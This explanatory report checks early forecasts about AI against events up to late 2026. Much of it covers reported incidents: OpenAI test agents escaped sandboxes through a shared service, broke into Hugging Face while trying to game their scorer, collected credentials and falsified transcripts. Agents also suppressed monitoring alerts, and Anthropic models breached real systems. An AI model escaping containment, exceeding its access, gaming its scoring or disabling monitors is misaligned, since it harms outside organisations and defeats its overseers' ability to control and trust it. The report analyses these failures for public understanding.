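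### More than 25 years

According to AI Impacts, Etzioni's March 2016 poll set a demanding standard for superintelligence, because the machine also had to surpass the best people in wisdom and social skills. None of the 80 fellows expected this within ten years. All of them were correct on this point, since no such machine existed when that period ended in March 2026.

The other answers are harder to judge. Six fellows chose 10 to 25 years, a period that has only just begun and runs to March 2041. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" cannot be proved right until that date, but could be proved wrong sooner. The 20 who chose "never" can only be proved wrong. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was worth thinking about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more.

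Many experts have since given dates that fit the majority's answer. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast of thousands of AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Superintelligence in Etzioni's sense would probably come later. The same forecast gave 2116 as the date for every occupation. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the gap between the two dates shows that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

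In the same survey a year before, the earlier date was 2060. A forecast that can move by thirteen years in one year is only weak support for the 54 fellows.

Other forecasters think superintelligence could come much sooner. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there was a "substantial chance" that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027. He put the chance below 50 percent, but "not so far under". He also reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the cleaning robot, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting, and he advised readers to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving then.

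Mowshowitz criticised people who changed their forecasts only after METR's report on Anthropic, since the companies had been describing the same trend for months. The complaint is fair, but it also shows how unstable the short forecasts are, because one report with most of its evidence removed was enough to change them. Eleven years after ITIF's debate, forecasts still range from months to many decades.

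### Cars that drive themselves

The Stanford panel was most confident about transport. It wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and expected cars to become better drivers than people. It also cited a forecast, which proved entirely wrong, that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020. The forecast came from an article whose headline predicted 10 million of them on the road by then.

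The panel's own wording is vaguer, so whether its forecast was right depends on what "soon" and "commonplace" mean. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in the United States with nobody at the wheel, El Español reported, about 180 times the total the panel gave for Google's cars in 2016. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

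Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for fewer than one mile in 15,000. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from the state's regulator to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but that it drove nearly half of its miles without passengers.

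The panel did better on safety. Waymo reports that its cars have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Waymo has an interest in a favorable comparison, but the difference is large enough that its cars would still be safer even if the method had quite big errors.

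The cars can be safe on average and still mishandle some situations. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The state's motor vehicle department said the cars were an immediate threat to public safety because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for paying customers in all its markets. In 2016 the panel had listed "the many unexpected events" on the road as one reason people once thought city driving was too complex for a machine.

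Ten years later, the panel's forecast of "soon" has proved wrong, though it might still be right about 2030, at least in some cities. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in under two years, and two more tenfold increases would bring them to about 50 million a week, or roughly one for every seven Americans. That would require many more cars and approval from regulators such as California's, so it is far from certain.

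### The sandwich

Atkinson's joke that people will be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich" contains a forecast about robots, but it has no date, so nobody can say it has failed. In late 2026, robots that could prepare lunch in an unfamiliar kitchen were still not ordinary household appliances. The Stanford panel was more hopeful and thought new research on how robots handle objects would reach the home "perhaps around 2025", though only for narrow jobs.

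In 2016, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence also explained why robots might lag behind other AI. Deep learning needs very large sets of labelled examples, and these are far harder to collect for a robot's movements than for photographs. A robot can learn by trial and error instead, but it must do so without breaking itself or anything else.

The problem gets worse as a task takes more steps. If making a sandwich takes 20 steps, such as opening the fridge, finding the cheese and unscrewing a jar, a robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish without a mistake only about 67 percent of the time. To reach 98 percent for the whole sandwich, it must get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. Errors also compound for software agents, but a program that writes a faulty line of code can run a test, see the error and easily try again, while a robot that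 drops the jar has to deal with broken glass.

Atkinson was probably right that making a sandwich would be hard for machines, but he was wrong to treat it as a measure of how smart they would become. A model that can do hours of a programmer's work can easily list the steps for making a sandwich. It lacks a reliable body to carry them out, but a program that writes software or trades shares does not need one.

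## The claim that people would keep AI under control, tested against events

Atkinson predicted that nobody would build human-level machines unless they were largely safe, and Obama joked about pulling the plug. Both had in mind machines more general than the agents of 2026, so their ideas can't be tested directly yet. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These cases are evidence of how companies behave when they don't know whether a system is safe, and of how quickly they notice when it isn't.

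### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The tests mostly used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another.

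The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), stuck agents found flaws in a software service that the sandboxes shared. They used the service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, and then looked for help outside the company. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93 percent were among the unsolved 198.

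Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could already get the test's answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI wrote that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

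The delivery van example has the same fault. The agents were trying to raise a score, and the score included no penalty for breaking into a stranger's computers. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the research model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But the group did not act as one, since some agents refused to take part and others interfered with one another's work.

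Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and looked mostly at one week in July. They let the company remove confidential information, but wrote that it had removed nothing important without their saying so. They took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

### Building first and checking afterwards

Read literally, Atkinson's prediction failed. OpenAI built a model that attacked another company while OpenAI was testing how dangerous the model was. Companies can't find out what a model can do until they have built and tested it, so at most Atkinson could have predicted that they would not *sell* an unsafe one.

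That narrower prediction did better. OpenAI had left off many of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. When it later repeated the test with the public ChatGPT's settings, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic likewise wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did.

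These are the companies' own measurements. Even a hundredfold reduction can still leave a problem when the number of agents is large. If 5 percent of agents attack outside systems with the safeguards off, and 0.05 percent (one in 2,000) do with them on, a company that starts 40,000 agents would still have 20 attackers.

Atkinson also relied on buyers to avoid products that hurt them. Buyers' choices could not protect Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was not for sale.

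### How long people took to notice

People can shut down an AI in time only if someone recognizes the need to. OpenAI's agents left their first message on the shared service on 12 May. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. They closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the board. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new one.

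The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI found this out when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

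Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think it faded by 13 July because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs and the rest had found nothing useful. Shutdown did work on 19 July, when OpenAI began turning off the agents still running, but by then some of them had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of them its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other, so the test computers were connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. The first cases dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic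 told them.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model broke in, then stopped once it had worked out that its target was real. Anthropic found the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but warned that three cases are not an experiment.

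Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is a fair description, since the incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and somebody had left the connection open. But it gives little support to the argument that people would keep AI under control, because people's misunderstandings count against that argument as much as a machine's faulty goals do.

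OpenAI found another case on 11 August while reviewing its records. On 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines had entered an Australian government health portal without permission, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

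| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | The same day | About 15 minutes |

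The last row shows an improvement. After July, OpenAI began monitoring the written reasoning of its agents in tests, and it estimated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In the September incident, an agent assigned to identify the writer of a blog post found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. An alert went out after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

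Even so, the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. But Mediafax reported that the monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these escapes, and that staff sometimes assumed an agent had not escaped because it failed to get the information it sought. The worst this agent did was question a chatbot. In July, though, more than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours of its first message.

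A person beside the power cord also depends on honest records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. A later finding is more worrying for Obama's plan. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The off-switch game models whether a machine has a reason to leave its switch alone, but a machine that can suppress alerts has less need to interfere with the switch.

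### Companies did stop

Substantial evidence also supports the claim. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it also temporarily halted training. For about two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and moved staff to security and alignment. It reported "significant cost and delays" to its research.

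After the September incident, OpenAI paused training a second time. One of its staff wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, so nobody could run those models. That month OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

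In another case, discussed on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, OpenAI had trained a model to work persistently for long periods, and the model sometimes treated its sandbox as another obstacle to overcome. OpenAI had given few people access to the model and was monitoring it, so the company noticed the behavior, paused access, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This response was very close to what Dietterich had recommended in 2015.

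In 2026 two leading companies paused highly valuable work despite having rivals, so competition did not make every pause impossible. No catastrophe followed any of the incidents, and Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The pauses came after incidents, however, and Obama wanted somebody to pull the plug before general AI arrived. A policy of stopping after an incident works only if the first serious incident is small enough to survive. The record so far is weak evidence that it will be. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Even if each of these was a fair test, 80 incidents without a catastrophe would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of catastrophe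 per incident is below about 4 percent. Most people would put the chance far lower for the agents of 2026, but they would do so because these agents have limited abilities, and companies are working to remove those limits. One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and "might be the last one we get". This was a personal opinion and does not appear in the joint report.

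### Who decides to stop

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 so that it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every laboratory followed this rule, at most one would pause at a time, and none would when the leaders were close together.

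Such a rule rests on the reasoning Musk gave the governors in 2017, which undermines Atkinson's prediction that companies would hold back for reasons of their own. Anthropic's decision in July shows that a company can stop for reasons other than a pledge, but halting a set of tests is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model while a rival releases one.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that called for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the companies could still decide whether to stop. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups, including METR, study its internal systems, according to Inc. Russia. One of them, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance,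 and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

California tried to take part of the decision away from OpenAI on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and asked a court to order safer testing and impose penalties. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quoted his office's claim that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has. The court has not yet tested the claims. The state relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than rules about AI. These laws let a judge act after something has gone wrong.

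Congress was still discussing stronger rules. One bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that lawmakers were also pushing for kill switches, an idea Obama had joked about.

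Outsiders can't ask a company to stop something they don't know about. OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune*. By the start of October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. It did publish a long technical report on the worst of them, and in September it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it is unsure how much they matter.

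### Did fear of catastrophe crowd out nearer problems?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the part of the wrong-priority argument that concerns public opinion. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which already worried them much more.

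This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, but it is less informative about money and staff. A foundation with $10 million to give away cannot spend the same dollar on addressing biased hiring software and on controlling superintelligence, however many problems its directors care about. Legislatures also have limited time.

Such competition might not matter if the two kinds of work overlap. In *AI safety for everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed research on AI safety, most of it peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as how to make them harder to fool. They also thought that tying the field too closely to forecasts of extinction could put off researchers who care about safety but doubt those forecasts. Atkinson did not mention that alarm could harm safety work in this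 way.

Near-term and long-term concerns about AI overlap most in security. In July 2026 algorithms broke into an American company without any person directing them to. The attack combined the danger that Obama had told his security team to worry about with the one he had told it to worry about later. Many of the remedies, such as better isolated computers and faster alarms, help against both criminals and a company's own agents. This supports the White House's 2016 argument that near-term policy hardly depends on whether officials fear superintelligence. Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, which supports people who wanted ordinary security to come first.

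Bonta blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, rather than on rogue machines. If he is right, the main conflict at OpenAI was between safety and speed, and long-term worries had little to do with it. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that staff had taken security concerns to executives and the board. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

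The evidence on harm to users is only indirect. In October 2026, with rogue agents in the news, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had encouraged people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Their attorneys general were evidently able to pursue a present harm while others investigated the cyberattacks, though nobody can tell how many more such cases they would have brought in a quieter year. The chatbot lawsuits also don't show how long-term worries affect budgets for work on bias or jobs, which is harder to trace.

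The loss of control led OpenAI to move staff to a more immediate problem, security. One source told Reuters that in August the company reassigned about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems.

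## What the critics and their institutions said later

Most of the critics had returned to the subject well before the break-ins of 2026. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write essays and computer programs on request. Within months, two public statements revived the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that the call had more than 1,000 signatories by March 29. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier suspected that growing complexity might limit how far machines could improve.

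On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several people from the institutions that had pushed back signed it, including Eric Horvitz, who created AI100; Kevin Scott of Microsoft; Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the 2016 Stanford panel; and Bill Gates, who in 2017 had told people not to panic.

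These signatures are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they look. The sentence they signed gives no date or probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 percent can sign it and still think Musk's talk of demons was silly. Scott was still calling AI a tool a year later. The Stanford panel had denied only an imminent threat, so Brynjolfsson could sign both documents without contradicting himself.

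That spring, Horvitz told *Fortune* he would prefer faster research to a six-month pause, which he considered ill-defined. Thomas Dietterich refused to sign the March letter, saying its rhetoric was scary and its policy proposals were weak. Yann LeCun rejected the May sentence, arguing that superhuman AI did not exist. He thought it was premature to discuss making such a system safe before anyone had a basic design for dog-level AI.

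### ITIF and Andrew Ng

ITIF answered the March letter through its Center for Data Innovation, under the headline *The Sky Is Not Falling* (ITIF, 2023), and told governments to "accelerate, don't pause". It had used the same metaphor at the 2015 debate, where it asked whether the sky was "really falling". In May 2023, two of the Center's analysts, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, expanded on this position in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They argued that fears about a new technology tend to rise, peak and then fade as people get used to it, and that lawmakers should not act at the peak.

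Many fears have followed this course, but a lawmaker cannot tell from the pattern whether a particular fear is justified. Doctors who warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s were right, and for decades their warnings also seemed to have faded. In 2016 Atkinson listed five myths about AI. In 2024 he and David Moschella published *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, a book about 40 myths on privacy, jobs, AI and the wider economy.

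Andrew Ng also kept his view, but he gave more reasons for it and tested one of them. In April 2023 he and LeCun held an online discussion against the pause. After the extinction statement he wrote that the dangers to large parts of humanity that came to his mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to them, so he wanted AI to go faster.

Ng then talked to people who disagreed with him, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In June 2023 the two announced they agreed that researchers should try to reach a consensus on AI's risks, as climate scientists have on climate change, and that existing models do understand something of the world. Ng had stressed in 2015 how differently programs and people learn, so the second point was a concession about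 the technology, though not about the danger.

That December he described an experiment in his newsletter, *The Batch*. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a global nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon dioxide, and told it that people were the largest source of the gas. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function. It proposed measures such as a publicity campaign on climate change instead.

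Ng's result is decent evidence against Dietterich and Horvitz's old worry about systems that carry out instructions too literally. Language models are trained on so much human writing that they can usually infer what a person would not want. But Ng tested how a model responds to a badly worded request, and a faulty goal can also come from training, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

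In October 2023 Ng also told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Strict licensing would hurt small rivals more than Google or OpenAI. He has a point about the incentive, and by 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories were calling for limits. But AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes proposals from September 2026 that included outside evaluators with offices and badges inside the leading companies, and limits on the pace of those companies' own progress. A company that only wanted to keep out small competitors would have asked for rules that restricted it less.

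In 2024 he opposed a California bill on the safety of large models, which the governor vetoed. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and said that governments should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology. The Stanford panel had taken much the same position in 2016. The comparison works for a model that does nothing until somebody builds a product around it. It fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because OpenAI had not yet built a product with the research model that did most of the damage, so a regulator who looked only at uses would have had nothing to inspect.

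### Brooks keeps score

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For each event he gave a year before which it would not happen, a year by which it would, or the words "not in my lifetime". Few people on either side of the dispute have made such specific predictions and committed to reviewing them.

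One entry was a robot that seems "as intelligent, as attentive" as a dog, which he did not expect before 2048. He added that this was much harder than most people imagine, a remark Hiltzik (2026) quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* column *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*.

ChatGPT did not change his view of machines. He told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2023 that large language models are good at saying "what an answer should sound like", which is not the same as what it should be. He was applying his old distinction between performance and competence to a new program. The distinction still fits many chatbot errors, but it fits less well for an agent that writes code, runs it and corrects it until it works, because then the answer has to be right.

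Brooks admitted to misses in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), which has sections on what he "nearly got wrong" and on surprises he had missed eight years earlier. Later in 2026 he dropped the long tables. He explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the dates still to come were getting sparser and that many things had gone in directions nobody had expected. He will keep the yearly update for the same three sets of technologies.

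Brooks will also score himself on *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which run to 1 January 2036. He expected that developers would have to surround language models with other mechanisms to keep them boxed in, and that most of these mechanisms had yet to be invented. He was thinking of stupid or harmful mistakes, not a takeover. Still, he had called AI a tool and not a threat in 2014, and he was now forecasting a decade of work on containing it.

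Brooks's scorecard cannot settle the argument about catastrophe. If no robot as good as a dog exists in 2047, he will have been right about robots, but software without a body could still have caused great harm by then.

### Etzioni's canaries

In *How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization*, a February 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni proposed checking whether he was wrong by watching for several achievements that would be early signs of human-level AI. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. He quoted Ng's remark about Mars and wrote, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct."

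This was better than his poll of 2016, because anyone could check it. The signs have had mixed fortunes.

| Etzioni's sign | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A program formulates its own learning problems, which people normally do for it | Agents launched and monitored training runs, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful |
| Cars drive as well as people | Waymo reported far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but only in cities it had mapped |
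| AI doctors | Programs read scans and suggested treatments, and doctors still decided |
| Limited versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation | Models passed short ones |

The last row is based on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes of small talk is an easy test, and hardly anyone took the result as a sign that human-level AI was close. This is awkward for the method, because if people can always decide afterwards that a warning sign was the wrong kind, no sign will ever count.

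Etzioni also assumed that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off switches and agree on limits. Miners knew from experience roughly how much warning a canary gave them, but nobody has that experience with AI, and Etzioni did not estimate how long the warning would be.

Oren Etzioni did not treat the arrival of ChatGPT as one of the warning signs he had described. In June 2023 he told the *New York Times* that "hypothetical" was "a polite way of phrasing" what he thought of talk about existential risk. In 2024 he turned to a problem he considered more important and started TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that offered journalists free tools for detecting faked political images, video and audio. He closed it after the American election.

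### Zuckerberg and Schmidt

Of the critics, Mark Zuckerberg changed his position the most. In July 2024 he published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which defended giving Meta's models away. Under unintentional harm, he included the worry that models might pursue a goal so hard that they damage humanity. He had not mentioned this careful version of the warning when he spoke from his garden in 2017. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

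In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and on 30 July he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He expected it to raise "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He promised that each person would have a superintelligence for their own purposes, whereas rivals, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and let people live on handouts from the proceeds.

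He no longer considered such machines too remote to discuss, and he had qualified his claim of a year earlier that openness made AI safer. He cited progress inside his own company. He also had a reason to predict that the machines would arrive soon, because he was hiring researchers at very high salaries and needed investors to accept the cost.

Zuckerberg's opinion about speed did not change. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, said that AI development needed to slow down. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports the view that a company can be careful without a common rule, but Musk's 2017 argument was about what happens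 when a careful company's rivals are not careful. AP reported that competition, both domestic and with China, was among the main obstacles to any slowdown.

Eric Schmidt had said in 2018 that Musk was wrong. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired three months later to run his new laboratory. The three thought superintelligence could upset the balance between nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival close to building it would have reason to sabotage the project, for example by attacking its computers, and they hoped this threat would deter everyone from racing ahead. That would work only if each state could see how far the others had got. Schmidt had not made uncontrollable machines his main concern, as Musk had, but he no longer thought the subject a distraction from AI's benefits.

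### Obama

Barack Obama's priorities changed the least after 2016. At Hamilton College in April 2025, he told students that the best AI models could already write code better than 60 or 70 percent of programmers, and that much routine work of this kind would disappear. In May he shared articles on social media about AI's effect on jobs, including a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about office work, and urged people to debate the issue now. In 2016 he had left the problem of general AI to "our kids, or our grandkids", but he now thought there was little time left to discuss jobs.

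### AI100 after 2016

The second AI100 panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in 2021. Littman said the report reflected a shift in public conversation from excitement to concern about fair and ethical use, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). Stanford's summary, *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* (Stanford HAI), described a turning point at which people must pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse.

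The first panel had opened with what people need not fear. Littman's panel answered a direct question about AI's most pressing dangers. It named techno-solutionism (the belief that AI can fix any problem), the use of statistics to decide matters of justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine, but not machines that escape control. The panel was therefore much more worried than its predecessor, but no closer to Bostrom's view. If anything, it strengthened the argument that catastrophe was the wrong priority, because it described the nearer problems in detail.

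Horvitz and the leaders of AI100 went further after ChatGPT. In March 2023 Horvitz co-wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* with other Microsoft researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck, the first author. They tested an early version of GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, law and other subjects, and thought people could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete general AI. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version, so the claim deserved caution.

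A year later he wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) with Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone. They thought the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity comparable to the industrial revolution. They considered research on AI's short-term and long-term effects critically important, and regretted the growing divide between the people who study each. Stone had chaired the 2016 panel, and in 2018 he and Barbara Grosz had still called general-purpose AI "science fiction".

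The third panel used the same phrase to make the opposite point in its report of 10 November 2026, *AI Goes Mainstream*. One of the report's twelve main findings, listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Norvig had doubted that intelligence alone confers much power, though he signed the extinction statement in 2023. Walsh had called Musk's remarks to the governors "alarmist".

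Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the panel's evidence, including the Hugging Face attack. An agent that breaks out of a test to cheat is a small example of what Bostrom and Russell described. It is enough to justify the word "emerging", but it does not show that a takeover is likely. The sentence is as easy to quote alone as the one about the "imminent threat" was in 2016, and readers could exaggerate its meaning just as much in the other direction.

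The panel also covered military uses of AI, which AI100 had chosen to leave out in 2016. It reported that people had let machines decide on lethal strikes in active conflicts without human intervention, and it called for new rules of combat. The panel cited evidence about human behavior that bears on whether people will keep AI under control. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, the share of participants who behaved honestly fell from 95 percent to as little as 12 percent when they could hand a task to an AI and give it only a general goal, such as earning more money. People who would not lie themselves may be willing to set a goal that they expect a machine to reach by lying, and being able to switch the machine off does not help if its owner is content with the result.

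The 2021 panel had thought AI unlikely to acquire common-sense reasoning, and the success of language models proved it wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*. Wooldridge said nobody had foreseen that success. This is a slight exaggeration, as OpenAI had been building ever larger language models since 2019 because it expected them to keep improving. Wooldridge's new panel warned that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

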